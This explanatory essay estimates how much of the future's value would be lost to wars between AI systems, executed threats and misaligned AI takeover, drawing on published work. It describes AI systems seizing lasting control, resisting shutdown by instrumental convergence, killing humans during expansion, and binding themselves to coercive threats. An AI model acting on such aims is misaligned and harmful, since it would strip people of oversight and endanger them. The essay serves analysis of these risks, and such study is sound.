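# How much of the future's value would be lost to AI conflict, executed threats and misaligned takeover

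## What does it mean to lose a fraction of the future's value?

Advanced AI could reduce the value of the long-term future by different amounts, depending on what goes wrong. Three failures recur in the literature: fighting between AI systems, threats that one system makes against another and then carries out, and the seizure of control by a system whose goals nobody intended. To compare them, we need a common scale and a statement of what the future would have been worth if nothing had gone wrong.

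AI conflict is fighting between AI systems, or between groups that rely on them, that destroys resources or lives. *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, a study by the research organisation Center on Long-Term Risk, gives the example of AI systems mishandling a standoff like the one between the United States and the Soviet Union in the Cold War, leading to a nuclear war, or something far worse if weapons have advanced by then. Such a war is a bargaining failure, meaning that the parties end up with an outcome worse for all of them than some deal they could have made.

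An executed threat is a harm that one party commits to inflict if another refuses a demand, and then inflicts after the refusal. Suppose an AI system demands half of a rival's resources and binds itself, in a way the rival can verify, to create great numbers of suffering digital minds (minds that run on computers) if the rival refuses. The rival refuses, and the system creates them. A threatener picks the harm because the target finds it terrible, whereas suffering in a war is mostly a by-product of a fight over something else.

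In a misaligned takeover, AI systems with goals their developers did not intend gain lasting control over the future against human wishes. This can happen without humans dying out. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, describes a superintelligent AI that disempowers humanity and creates a future of almost no value, but conserves some humans as humans have conserved giant pandas.

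### The value scale

All three outcomes can be placed on a scale that the philosopher William MacAskill uses in *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025), an essay written with Fin Moorhouse. The scale runs from 0, for human extinction with no morally valuable successor, to 1, for the best feasible future. The best feasible future is what humanity would achieve if things went exceptionally well, at about the 99.99th percentile of the possibilities, which is less than perfection. A score of 0 is equivalent to a universe with nothing that matters in it, provided we exclude whatever happens elsewhere regardless of humanity. The philosopher Hilary Greaves makes this exclusion explicit in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023). She equates the value of humanity's future with what would be lost if humanity went extinct immediately and painlessly, so the pleasures of aliens whom nobody ever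 meets do not count.

The value of a future F, on a scale from 0 to 1, is the probability p at which a gamble with chance p of the best feasible future, and extinction otherwise, is exactly as good as getting F for certain. A future worth 0.5 is therefore as good as a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction. Anyone who rates a pleasant and prosperous future at 0.3 must think it worse than that coin toss, though they may still think it wrong to toss the coin on everyone's behalf.

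For a future F that is worse than extinction, we compare extinction with a gamble between F and the best feasible future. Let p now be the chance of the best feasible future that makes the gamble exactly as good as extinction. Then p × 1 + (1 − p) × v(F) = 0, which gives v(F) = −p / (1 − p). If even odds are enough, F is worth −1. If it takes a 90% chance of the best feasible future to offset a 10% chance of F, F is worth −9, and at 99% it is worth −99. The scale has a maximum of 1 by stipulation, but how far it extends below zero depends on how bad a feasible future can get and how much weight a moral view gives to the bad.

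The method works only for moral views that rank all prospects consistently and on which every outcome is equal in value to some gamble. On views that give preventing suffering absolute priority, no gamble is equal in value to the worst futures, so the method can't assign those futures a number. On views that meet both conditions, a loss is the difference between two points on the scale, and Greaves notes that a value defined as a difference needs no privileged zero. The zero still matters morally, because a future below it is worse than no future.

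### Why resources beyond Earth dominate

Nearly all the resources a civilisation could ever use lie outside its home planet. MacAskill (2025), in the discussion under *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, points out that the Sun emits two billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth. He expects digital beings, which can live in far more environments than animals can, to make use of it. *Better Futures* counts 20 billion galaxies that a civilisation starting from Earth could affect. If value is proportional to resources, an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the value of the best feasible future, assuming that nobody else used the other galaxies very well.

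MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that essentially all the resources that will ever be available will be claimed in the first periods of space settlement, because a settled solar system may be easier to defend than to conquer, or because the first arrivals gain some other lasting advantage. They think settlement could begin within years or decades if AI sets off an explosive industrial expansion. On that account, an AI failure in the near future matters mainly because it affects who holds those resources and what they do with them, while the deaths and destruction on Earth, though enormous by ordinary standards, make up a tiny fraction of the value at stake.

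This arithmetic relies on the simplifying assumption of linearity, which means that value grows in proportion to the resources devoted to it. Each region of space then adds its own contribution, whatever happens in the others. Let s be a region's share of the accessible resources, and let q be the value of its use relative to the best use of the same resources. The best use has a q of 1, an empty or pointless use has a q of 0, and a harmful use has a negative q. The value of the future is the sum of s × q over all regions. As an invented example, suppose that half of all resources go to uses a fifth as good as the best, and the rest lie idle. The value of the future is then 0.1. If a tenth of all resources, taken from the idle part, then go to uses as bad as the best use is good, the value falls to 0.

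A high score therefore requires control over many galaxies, but that control is far from sufficient. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that the best uses of resources probably yield much more value per unit than almost any others, just as the most intense experiences seem to far exceed ordinary ones. A civilisation of free and happy people could fill the universe and still have a low average q.

Many people will not accept what linearity implies. If a hundred billion people lived wonderfully happy lives within the solar system, generation after generation, that would achieve almost none of the future's possible value. Views that put a ceiling on total value reject linearity partly for this reason. The assumption is useful here because it lets us convert a loss of resources directly into a loss of value.

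### The baseline

Losses are measured from a baseline, b, which is the value of the future if none of the three failures happens. The baseline need not be near 1, and MacAskill's guess for futures in which humanity survives is below 0.1. The conditional loss from a failure is b minus the value of the future given that failure. A takeover that reduces the future's value from a baseline of 0.1 to 0 therefore loses 0.1, which is everything people were on course to get but only a tenth of the scale.

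How far the baseline matters depends on where the failure leaves the future, as these invented figures show.

| Baseline b | Loss if half the value goes | Loss if the future falls to 0 | Loss if the future falls to −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.9 | 1.4 |

Losing half of the future's value is always half as bad as losing all of it. But how much worse it is to fall to −0.5 than to 0 depends on the baseline, which is how well the future would otherwise go. It is six times as bad if the baseline is 0.1, and only about one and a half times as bad if the baseline is 0.9. A more pessimistic baseline therefore shrinks the loss from a takeover or a war, and makes outcomes below zero worse by comparison. A loss can also exceed 100% of the baseline. For example, a fall from 0.1 to −0.5 is a loss of 600%.

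Comparing the future's value "given that the failure has happened" with the average across all worlds can overstate the loss the failure caused. A world where AI systems go to war is probably badly coordinated and would have wasted much of its future even without the war. MacAskill makes this point about extinction, noting that a world that needs saving is likely to have worse prospects than average. Suppose that b averages 0.1 across all worlds, and that war-prone worlds would reach 0.06 without a war and 0.03 with one. War-prone worlds that have a war then fall 0.07 below the average, but the war caused only 0.03 of that gap.

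Greaves separates the two quantities formally. Conditioning a probability distribution on an event reflects everything the event is evidence for, whereas "counterfactual imaging", the operation she favours, reflects only what the event would cause. In her example, a dictatorship has secretly made itself permanent. When the public finds out, its expectations for the future fall sharply, but the takeover caused the harm, not the discovery. The conditional loss should count only what the failure causes. Strictly, each failure has its own baseline, which is what the same world would have been worth without that failure, so using a single b for all three is an approximation.

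The failures can also overlap, so the total loss is not simply the sum of the three conditional losses. If a misaligned takeover has already reduced the future's value to 0, a later war between the victors has no value left to destroy, although an executed threat could still push the value below 0.

### Size, probability and what work can change

The expected loss from a failure is its conditional loss, which is how much value would be lost if it happened, multiplied by its probability. With a baseline of 0.1, a takeover that has a 20% chance of happening and would leave the future at 0 has an expected loss of 0.02. An executed threat that has a 1% chance of happening and would leave the future at −1.9 has the same expected loss, although its conditional loss is twenty times as large. These figures are illustrative.

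Published comparisons often give only the expected loss, which is the probability of a loss multiplied by its size. MacAskill, for example, supposes that humanity has an 80% chance of survival and that the future, if we survive, is worth 10% of the best feasible one. Guaranteeing survival would then gain 2% of the value of the best feasible future, while making every surviving future as good as possible would gain 72%, or 36 times as much. He describes this as a comparison of scale, but both numbers already include probabilities. The 2% is the expected loss from a 20% chance of losing 10% of the best feasible future's value.

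How much value a problem could destroy is a separate question from whether working on it would help. MacAskill distinguishes a problem's scale from its neglectedness (how little effort it receives) and its tractability (how much difference extra effort would make). He thinks the strongest argument against his own case for improving the futures in which humanity survives is that such work may not be tractable. He also suspects that this work generally ranks above work on risks of astronomical suffering, partly because those risks are hard to reduce. Someone could agree with that ranking and still believe that a large executed threat would be the worst thing that could happen.

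### Why "existential catastrophe" is too coarse

Much of the literature uses the term "existential risk", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced for a risk that threatens either the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life or the drastic and permanent loss of its potential. In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) objected that potential can be lost by degrees, and defined an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. Greaves turns this into a threshold measured against extinction, and suggests setting "a large fraction" at 90%, though 50% would also be reasonable.

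A threshold of this kind is useful for deciding which events deserve alarm, but poor for comparing how bad they are. If the threshold is a 50% loss, a war that reduces the future's value from 0.1 to 0.03 counts as an existential catastrophe and a war that reduces it from 0.9 to 0.6 does not, though the second destroys more than four times as much value. The category also has no limit on how bad an outcome can be, because Greaves includes anything about as bad as extinction "or worse", so a future at 0 and a future at −50 get the same label.

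Authors also use the terms differently. MacAskill counts only futures of roughly zero value as failures to survive, including a takeover by a valueless superintelligence. He treats astronomical suffering as part of the quality of futures in which humanity survives, but the same suffering could be an existential catastrophe under Greaves's definition.

*Beyond Existential Risk* quotes Bostrom's own caveat that the concept is most useful when likely futures divide sharply into very good and very bad ones. The paper doubts that they do, and notes that a permanent dictatorship could be anything from maximally bad to maximally good, depending on what the dictator wanted. It splits the benefit of an action into two terms, the change in the probability of catastrophe and the change in the value of the future if there is no catastrophe. That split works if every catastrophe has the same value. But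 an action that raised the future's value from −5 to 0, by leaving an empty universe instead of one where a threat was carried out on a vast scale, would add nothing to either term.

### A first ranking

Taken at face value, the definitions suggest an order of severity. A war destroys part of the future's value, because somebody survives it and keeps the remaining resources. A misaligned takeover destroys all of it, because the system in control pursues nothing of value. An executed threat can make the future's value negative, because the threatener chose the outcome for how bad it is.

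Each part of this order could be wrong. The Center on Long-Term Risk expects lesser bargaining failures to put a significant fraction of the resources of the cosmos at risk, but it says the worst could end in human extinction or something worse. A takeover leads to a future worth exactly 0 only if the AI systems in control create no significant good or bad. And an executed threat that consumed one hundredth of all resources, in uses as bad as the best use is good, would reduce the future's value by about 0.01, which is a tenth of the loss from a takeover when the baseline is 0.1.

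## How much value does a misaligned AI takeover destroy?

The usual answer is that a misaligned takeover destroys nearly all of the future's value. An AI system that takes lasting control will pursue its own goals with almost every resource humanity could have reached, and pursuing goals that don't aim at anything of moral value rarely produces much moral value. If b is the baseline and v is the value of the AI-run future, the loss is b − v. On this argument v is close to 0, so the loss is close to b.

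Every part of the argument has to be true. v would be higher if the AI's control lapsed after a century, if it left people a good share of the galaxies, or if its goals happened to produce something worthwhile. v would be negative if those goals produced something bad.

### Would control last?

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, treat an AI takeover as irreversible. They expect AI capabilities to grow much faster than human mental powers, even when people have better tools to think with. By their figures, computing power has historically grown by 20–30% a year. At 25% a year, it would be about 70,000 times as large after fifty years. People who couldn't prevent a takeover would find it harder to reverse each year.

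The AI would also have reasons to hold on to power. Under Nick Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, which Growiec and Prettner rely on, almost any open-ended goal gives a system reason to preserve itself, keep its goals intact and acquire resources. Whether its goal is to prove theorems or make paperclips, an AI will achieve more if nobody can switch it off or rewrite it. Growiec and Prettner expect a single system to end up in control, because software can copy itself perfectly onto all available hardware and small differences in intelligence compound when systems improve themselves.

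This makes it unlikely that humans would regain control. It is less clear that one fixed set of goals would govern the galaxies for ever. Growiec and Prettner themselves warn that an AI's goals may be unstable, and messages between copies of a system in different galaxies could take millions of years to arrive, which gives the copies' goals time to drift apart. But drift raises v only if it tends towards something valuable, and random changes to a worthless goal will mostly produce another worthless goal.

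### Who would get the resources?

How much the AI controls depends partly on how it came to power. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, covers only takeovers in which misaligned AIs seize effectively all power. He excludes cases where AIs acquire power by paying or trading with humans and largely keep their side of the deals. Growiec and Prettner define takeover more broadly, including cases where people hand over decisions voluntarily because companies and armies that wait for slow human judgement lose to rivals that don't.

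Giving up control by contract could preserve much more value than losing it in a seizure. If people kept a contractual right to a tenth of all resources and used that share as well as they would have in the baseline, the future would be worth at least 0.1b, provided the AIs did no harm with the rest. After a seizure, people would have no contract to enforce and would get only what the AI chose to give them.

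An AI that took over might choose to let people live. Greenblatt guesses that about 50% of people now alive would die in a takeover, on average, and that the chance of human extinction is around 25%. He defines death broadly, so that it includes rewriting someone's mind without consent so thoroughly that they become a very different person. He calls his notes low-effort and the topic very speculative.

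Most of the danger in his account comes from industrial expansion. An AI that builds as fast as it can might boil the oceans or take the Earth apart for materials, and people would die as a side effect. Keeping them alive would probably delay the expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year, so the AI would lose well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. If it instead scanned people's brains and ran them as software, it might lose only a trillionth. Because these losses are so small, a very slight wish to keep humans alive could be enough for the AI to do so.

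Greenblatt thinks it about 85% likely that an AI would have such a wish. Its training might make it care a little about people. It might also expect a reward from others who care, such as aliens it meets later, or distant civilisations it can never contact but whose behaviour it can predict (known as acausal trade). There is about a 20% chance that a slight wish would not be enough. The AI might be so impatient that a month's delay seems a serious loss, or be in a race with other AIs, or never get round to something it cares so little about. That leaves about a 70% chance that the wish exists and is enough. Allowing for AIs that care much more, or don't want to expand quickly, he estimates a 15% chance of extinction from industrial expansion.

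He adds about 4% for AIs that actively want to kill people and 5% for killing that helps the takeover succeed, to reach roughly 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die, which brings the total to around half.

A reader who commented on the notes puts the chance that an AI would care about humans even a little at no more than 10–15%. The reader's main reason is that training an AI to care about humans for their own sake, in a way that survives superintelligence, would take so much success at alignment (giving AI systems the goals their developers intend) that the takeover probably wouldn't happen. If we replace Greenblatt's 85% with 15% and keep his other assumptions, the chance that an AI's slight concern for people saves them from industrial expansion falls from about 70% to 12%, and extinction becomes the most likely result.

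This disagreement matters enormously for eight billion people, and on moral views that give most weight to people now alive, it matters more than anything the AI does with distant galaxies. But it makes almost no difference on the value scale. The same reader imagines an AI that dislikes killing humans but values using a star a hundred times as much as letting humans use it. Such an AI would slow down to keep people alive and then take all the stars. Redwood Research gives a 30% chance to a stronger concern for humans, but even that starts at only a thousandth of what the AI cares about. If people got a thousandth of all resources as a result, and used them as well as in the baseline, v would be 0.001b.

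### Would the AI's goals produce anything good?

If people get so little, v depends on what the AI does with everything else. Growiec and Prettner begin from Bostrom's orthogonality principle, that any level of intelligence can go with any final goal, so a system clever enough to take over the world could still have making paperclips as its only goal. The principle doesn't predict which goals training is likely to produce.

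Goodhart's law gives a reason to expect bad outcomes from a misaligned takeover. A measure that tracks what we want tends to stop tracking it once someone optimises hard for the measure. For example, reported life satisfaction is a fair guide to how people's lives are going, but an AI that maximised it might fill galaxies with simple programs that report perfect satisfaction and feel nothing. Growiec and Prettner add that humanity doesn't know exactly what it wants, especially from a future with radically different technology, so developers can only train an AI on approximations.

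How bad a poor approximation is depends on how easily a future can lose its value. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue in *No Easy Eutopia* (2025) that one flaw could be enough to lose most of it. They describe a future full of "happiness machines", beings that feel constant bliss but have no meaningful autonomy or growth. This could be close to the best feasible future if conscious experience is all that matters, but it may have lost almost all its value if knowledge, friendship and achievement matter too. A future of identical, excellent lives could likewise be superb or nearly worthless, depending on whether diversity matters.

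They suggest treating the value of a future as a product of many factors. In an invented example, a future that scores 0.8 on each of five factors is worth about 0.33, while one that scores 1 on four factors and 0.05 on the fifth is worth only 0.05. In a shorter version of the argument, Forethought adds that most of these choices have no safe option that would satisfy most reasonable moral views.

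Moorhouse and MacAskill write about futures in which humanity survives, so their argument applies to a takeover only by analogy. The analogy is natural because if well-meaning people could easily fail to reach a good future, an AI that isn't trying to reach one should fail more often. But if good futures are this hard to reach, humans who stay in control will probably lose most of the value too, which lowers the baseline and therefore the loss from a takeover. Someone who thinks good futures are easy to reach should expect b to be high, and should also be more open to the idea that an AI might reach one by accident.

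### Could the AI be a worthy successor?

An AI can have a good life without wanting good things, and what it wants usually matters more for the long-term future. Whether the AI itself was blissful or miserable, v would be near 0 if it filled the galaxies with unfeeling machinery and high if it filled them with free and happy beings. The exception is an AI that fills the universe with copies of itself, because most experiences would then be its own.

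An AI that took over might still have goals of some value. AI systems learn human concepts from human writing, and developers try to give them decent aims. A takeover would show that developers had failed to make the system obedient, but they might have partly succeeded in making it kind. Its goals could also be worth something without matching ours. If we found a distant civilisation with its own strange forms of art and friendship, few of us would think its galaxies were wasted.

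Suppose we simulated a planet like the Earth until intelligent life evolved on it, and then handed that civilisation control of our future. It would be misaligned in the sense that nobody had aimed its goals at ours. But its values would have come from much the same process as our own, so it's hard to see why its future should be worth 0 if ours is worth more than 0.

At most, this shows that some misaligned AIs would make good successors. Companies build AI systems by rewarding them for completing tasks, a very different process from evolution. Social animals evolved sympathy because it helped them and their relatives survive, and a system that learns to write software or run a supply chain may have no comparable need for it. Such a system might pursue its goal for ever without benefiting anyone, like a company that keeps maximising profit after its owners are gone. That outcome is as easy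 to picture as the child who grows up with odd tastes, which is how people who expect to be proud of our AI descendants tend to imagine them.

It is also uncertain whether an AI that took over would be conscious, and no accepted theory of consciousness settles the question. Humans may be conscious because of accidents in their evolutionary history that a capable machine would not repeat. On many moral views, an AI that feels nothing and creates nothing that feels would produce no value. But AI systems could also be more conscious than we are.

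Defenders of AI successors fairly point out that most people don't devote their resources to creating as much moral value as possible, and there is little reason to assume that their descendants would. A takeover destroys no value if the AI creates as much value as humans actually would (b). But people who keep control can still hand it over later, once they understand these questions better, whereas a takeover removes that choice.

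### Would a takeover by humans be worse?

In some worlds, the alternative to an AI takeover is a person or small group using obedient AI to seize control. There is a serious argument that such a human takeover would be worse.

Evolution often rewarded people for selfishness and cruelty, and ordinary life often does too, but developers can choose what they reward in an AI and can watch its behaviour much more closely than any society watches its members. People who seize absolute power are also likely to be unusually ruthless, and some are vengeful or sadistic, while an AI with alien goals would have no particular reason to be cruel. A human ruler might also make mistakes that a far more intelligent system would avoid when dealing with threats from rival powers.

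How much value a takeover destroys depends heavily on what we can infer about whoever carried it out. Suppose three possible human rulers would create futures worth 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and three possible AIs would create futures worth 0, 0.8 and 1. The AIs are better on average, at 0.6 against 0.5. But if only the worst of each group would try to seize power, a human takeover leads to a future worth 0.3 and an AI takeover to one worth 0. We know roughly how much human values vary but much less about how much AI values might, so an AI takeover could imply much worse goals than a human takeover would.

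The reply is that seizing power mainly shows a disregard for rules and other people's consent, which a system with good long-term goals could also have. If all three AIs were equally likely to take over, and all three humans were too, the AIs would still do better on average. These numbers are invented, and no real ones exist because no person or AI has ever taken over the world.

Other objections concern the training. The more of an AI's training consists of completing tasks for automatic rewards, the less reason there is to expect the AI to be kind, and neural networks often learn goals their trainers didn't intend. Good behaviour from a system that humans can still correct is weak evidence of how it would behave once they can't. Almost no human ruler would want everyone dead, because most of what people want, including admiration and obedience, involves other people. If humans survive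 with some influence, a later generation might change course.

That last group of objections is less reassuring than it sounds. Past tyrants needed human soldiers and workers, but a ruler with advanced AI would not need them and might come to prefer artificial companions to people. The same technology could keep the ruler alive indefinitely, so a better successor might never take over.

This comparison affects the loss through b, because a human takeover is one of the futures in which none of the three failures happens. If the alternative to an AI takeover worth 0 is a dictatorship worth 0.05, the AI takeover loses 0.05, rather than the 0.1 it would lose against an average baseline. If the dictatorship would have been worth −0.02, the AI takeover is an improvement. The argument is most convincing about the worst human rulers, and gives less reason to think the average AI takeover would leave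 a future of much value.

### How v could fall below zero

An AI could create a great deal of suffering without wanting to. Pain evolved in animals because it helps to steer behaviour, and workers or programs that can feel pain might be the most efficient ones for some of an AI's jobs. Simulations could also cause suffering. Brian Tomasik writes in an essay on the website Reducing Suffering that a paperclip maximiser, an AI that cares only about making as many paperclips as possible, would have no objection to simulating humans and animals in unbearable pain if the results were useful to it.

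How much this lowers v depends on how many such minds there are and how badly they suffer. If a thousandth of all resources went to them, and that use were as bad as the best use is good, v would fall by 0.001. For v to reach −0.1, the AI would have to devote a tenth of all resources to uses that bad, or all of them to uses a tenth as bad. That is a lot for a by-product, but it would be more plausible if very simple programs could suffer, because ordinary computation might then involve suffering on a vast scale.

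Tomasik's main concern is a "near miss", in which developers get the AI's goals almost right. In one example, MisconfiguredMinds, people ask an AI to fill the universe with happy creatures. The AI has a slightly wrong idea of what a happy mind is, so the minds it creates suffer from conditions like severe depression. Such a future could contain far more suffering than one full of paperclips, because the AI deliberately fills the universe with minds.

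In Tomasik's other example, SignFlip, an AI contains a perfect description of human values, but an error puts a minus sign in front of it, so the AI seeks whatever humans would consider worst. Tomasik hopes the example is unrealistic, and notes that independent checks or error-correcting memory could catch such a simple mistake. But small slips can reverse an instruction's meaning, which can do more harm than turning it into gibberish. In 2016 an aide to Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign told a colleague that a fraudulent email was "legitimate", and hackers got into the campaign chairman's account. The aide later said he had meant to type "illegitimate".

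If we extend Moorhouse and MacAskill's product of factors to allow negative scores, we can see why a nearly right AI is dangerous. An AI that ignores everything humans care about scores close to 0 on every factor, so the product is also close to 0. An AI that scores 0.9 on four factors and −0.9 on the fifth creates a future worth about −0.59. Its high scores on the first four, such as the number of minds and the richness of their experience, make its failure on the fifth much worse.

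If near misses are the only concern, some alignment research could be worse than none. Tomasik draws the risk as a hump. It is almost zero when nobody tries to align AI, rises as systems come closer to human values, and falls to zero when alignment is perfect. He doesn't know which side of the peak we are on.

He is also unsure whether near misses are worse overall than paperclip maximisers. A nearly aligned AI may know enough about human values to avoid creating the most extreme agony, while an indifferent AI would have no reason to avoid it. A nearly aligned AI may also create fewer minds because its idea of sentience is distorted. He worries most about SignFlip and more realistic failures like it, because they could be devastating enough to matter even at very low probabilities. For illustration, he supposes that an ordinary future would contain a millionth of the suffering that is physically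 possible. A one-in-a-million chance of an AI that creates the maximum would then double the expected amount.

### The loss at three values of v

All the figures below are illustrative, and follow from the formula b − v.

| Baseline b | Loss if v = 0 | Loss if v = 0.3b | Loss if v = −0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.6 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.63 | 1.0 |

v is 0 if an AI keeps control and turns the galaxies into things that have no feelings and no value. It is still roughly 0 if the AI also keeps eight billion people comfortable on Earth, because they account for a negligible share of the total possible value.

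v could reach 0.3b only if resources were put to good use on a cosmic scale. Humans might keep nearly a third of all resources and use them as well as in the baseline, which is more plausible if they bargained away their power than if they lost it by force. Alternatively, the AI's own goals might have merit. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that the AI's future would contain conscious minds living worthwhile lives, and that such a future would be 60% as good as the baseline, should put the expected v at 0.3b. The arguments about human concepts, partly successful training and worthy alien values all support a figure above 0, but they don't establish how far above.

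A v of −0.1 requires widespread suffering, which might come from simple programs that can suffer or from something like MisconfiguredMinds. SignFlip would be far worse than −0.1, because it pushes the future towards the lowest physically possible value.

Nobody knows which of these values is right, so a sensible estimate averages over them. Suppose there is a 75% chance that v is 0, a 20% chance that it is 0.3b and a 5% chance that it is −0.1. If the baseline b is 0.1, the expected v is 0.001 and the loss is 0.099, because the possible good and bad outcomes almost cancel out. If b is 0.5, the expected v is 0.025 and the loss is 0.475.

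If one percentage point of the 75% moves to an outcome like SignFlip, valued at −9, the expected v falls by 0.09. The loss then rises from 0.475 to 0.565 if the baseline is 0.5, and nearly doubles, from 0.099 to 0.189, if the baseline is 0.1.

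## How much value does a war between AI systems destroy?

A war between AI systems starts with at least two sides that each have something to lose, unlike a successful takeover, which leaves one system in charge of nearly everything. Each side therefore has a reason to settle the dispute without fighting. If they fight anyway, the cause affects how much value is destroyed, because it influences whether the war happens on one planet or across settled galaxies.

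### Why both sides would prefer a deal

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational leaders fight instead of making a deal, when both sides lose resources by fighting. Both would do better to agree beforehand on the division the war would end in, because each would keep the resources it would have lost. This is true even of a side that gains more from the war than it loses.

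A short model shows that such deals exist. Two AI systems, A and B, dispute resources with a total size of 1. If they fight, A takes everything with probability p, and otherwise B does. Fighting costs A an amount m and costs B an amount n, in the same units. A can expect p − m from a war, so it prefers any deal that gives it more than that. B can expect 1 − p − n. If a deal gives A a share x, B gets 1 − x, which beats war for B as long as x is less than p + n. Both sides therefore prefer a deal to war whenever

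p − m < x < p + n.

Suppose A has a 60% chance of winning, and fighting would destroy 0.1 of value for A and 0.15 for B. These numbers, like the others used with the model below, are invented. A prefers any deal that gives it more than 0.5 to war, and B prefers any deal that gives A less than 0.75. The range of deals acceptable to both is therefore 0.25 wide, which equals their combined losses from fighting. This range widens as war becomes more destructive.

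That is reassuring only if the two sides bear the costs themselves. The deaths of humans whom neither AI cares about do not widen the range. And an AI that wants its rival to suffer might gain from fighting, and then there may be no deal that both sides prefer to war. Fearon makes a similar exception for states that enjoy fighting for its own sake.

The model is also of little use when one side is vastly stronger. The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, compares this case to humans stepping on anthills, because the losses from a conflict shrink as the gap in power grows. If p is nearly 1 and m is nearly 0, A will only accept a deal that gives it almost everything. The result is a takeover, whether or not the two sides fight.

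### Why rational systems might fight anyway

Fearon finds two convincing explanations for wars between rational opponents. One is that each side has private information and a reason to misrepresent it. Suppose A has a secret weapon and knows that its chance of winning is 80%, while B thinks A's chance is 50%. With the same costs as before, A will accept no less than 0.7 and B will concede no more than 0.65, so no deal satisfies both. This happens whenever A's estimate of its own chances exceeds B's estimate of them by more than the combined cost of the war. A could announce that it has the weapon, but it would make the same claim without the weapon to get better terms. A demonstration would be more convincing, but it might show B how to defend itself.

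Goldstein, who writes about war between humans and AIs of roughly human-level power, expects such disagreements to be common because AI capabilities are hard to measure, the systems are hard to interpret, and nobody has fought with the weapons they would use. Two AI systems might judge each other better if they could inspect each other's code, though this could also reveal weaknesses that a rival would exploit.

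The other explanation is a commitment problem, where a deal would suit both sides but at least one of them would later have a reason to break it. Suppose A's chance of winning will rise from 60% to 90% next year. B can expect 0.25 from fighting now but less than nothing from fighting next year, when A could demand everything. A would promise B a permanent share of 0.3 to avoid an attack today, but it would have no reason to keep the promise once it was stronger, so B attacks now. Fearon argues that preventive wars come from this inability to make binding promises, and that a shift in power alone would not cause them. Goldstein thinks large shifts are likely with AI, because extra data and computing power can produce sudden jumps in ability, and because AI systems may improve themselves.

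There might also be no acceptable deal if the disputed thing can't be divided. Fearon doubts that this explains many wars, because rivals can usually offer other payments, take turns or draw lots. The political scientist Robert Powell (2006) argues that these cases are commitment problems. For example, two princes who both want a throne could toss a coin for it, but the loser might go to war rather than accept the result. AI systems disputing billions of galaxies should usually have something they can divide.

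### Two demands for 60%

AI systems may be better than states at making promises they can't break. Anthony DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, a plan for research on less harmful ways to bargain, suggests that an AI could hand control to a successor that must follow instructions others can check. It could then promise to cooperate if, and only if, its rival had made the same promise.

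But the same ability could start a war. In DiGiovanni's example, two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a disputed resource, and each needs time to verify what the other has done. Both may do this before either learns of the other's demand. The successors would then demand 120% of the resource between them, and neither could back down.

Neither AI has to be reckless for this to happen. Suppose the resource is worth 1, and each AI has an even chance of winning a war that would reduce its own payoff by 0.15, win or lose. Each expects 0.35 from fighting, so it would rather accept 0.4 than fight a rival already committed to taking 0.6. An AI that commits alone therefore gets 0.6. If neither commits, assume they split the resource equally.

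Committing is then worthwhile on average if the rival is less than two-thirds likely to do the same. If each commits with a probability of two-thirds, neither can do better by changing its policy, and they go to war about 44% of the time. If each side's loss from war triples to 0.45, the probability of committing falls to two-ninths and war happens only about 5% of the time. The average share of the resource destroyed falls from 13% to 4%, but a war that does break out destroys 90% of it instead of 30%.

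### What a war can take away

War can destroy resources, and the two sides can also use them up on weapons, defences and racing each other. Let w be the share of all reachable resources lost in these ways, and let b be the baseline value of the future without a war. If the survivors use the remaining resources as well as people would have without a war, the future is worth (1 − w) × b, and the loss is w × b. If a fifth of all reachable resources are lost, the loss is 0.02 when b is 0.1, and 0.1 when b is 0.5.

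Wars can also delay the settlement of space, wipe out everyone who would have settled it, or change who controls it. Delay puts some galaxies out of reach, which we can convert into an equivalent share of resources. Extinction with no worthwhile successor loses all of b, even if the war leaves every other star system untouched. (Harm that one side inflicts deliberately as leverage could take the future below zero.)

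For a change of control, let u be what the future would be worth if the winner had all the resources and the war had destroyed none of them. The future is then worth (1 − w) × u, so the loss is

w × b + (1 − w) × (b − u).

Suppose the future would be worth b = 0.1 without the war, the war uses up 1% of resources, and the winner would create a future worth u = 0.04. The destruction loses 0.001, and the change of control loses about 0.059. If the winner has better values than whoever would otherwise have been in charge, so that u is greater than b, the war could increase the value of the future.

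A war can change who controls the future, but in expectation this may not change how much the future is worth. Suppose system A would create a future worth 0.2 with all the resources, and system B a future worth 0. If value is proportional to resources, a deal that gives A 60% of them leads to a future worth 0.12. A war that A has a 60% chance of winning has the same expected value, minus whatever the fighting destroys. But the worse side may be more likely to win. A system that cares about people might refuse to use weapons that would kill billions of them, while its rival uses every weapon it has.

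### A war on Earth

A war fought before anyone has settled other star systems can destroy only a tiny share of the resources at stake. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, a technical report on fast settlement, estimates that the reachable universe contains around 10²² stars. If a war used up the entire solar system but left someone able to settle elsewhere, w would be about 10⁻²².

Delay destroys more value than this, because the expansion of the universe carries galaxies out of reach. According to Sandberg, a traveller at the speed of light could eventually reach points up to 15.4 billion light-years (4.71 billion parsecs) away. Each year of delay shortens the reach of probes travelling at nearly that speed by about one light-year. Volume grows with the cube of the radius, so the share of volume lost is about three times the share of the radius lost. The annual loss calculated from Sandberg's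 distance is therefore 3 divided by 15.4 billion, or about 2 parts in 10 billion.

A century's delay puts about 2 parts in 100 million of the reachable volume out of range. If 20 billion galaxies are within reach, that is about 400 galaxies, and with a baseline of 0.1 the loss is 0.000000002. Starlight that goes unused during the delay adds a loss of similar size, since a century is a hundred-millionth of the Sun's roughly ten-billion-year lifetime. A delay would have to last about 50 million years to put 1% of the reachable volume out of range.

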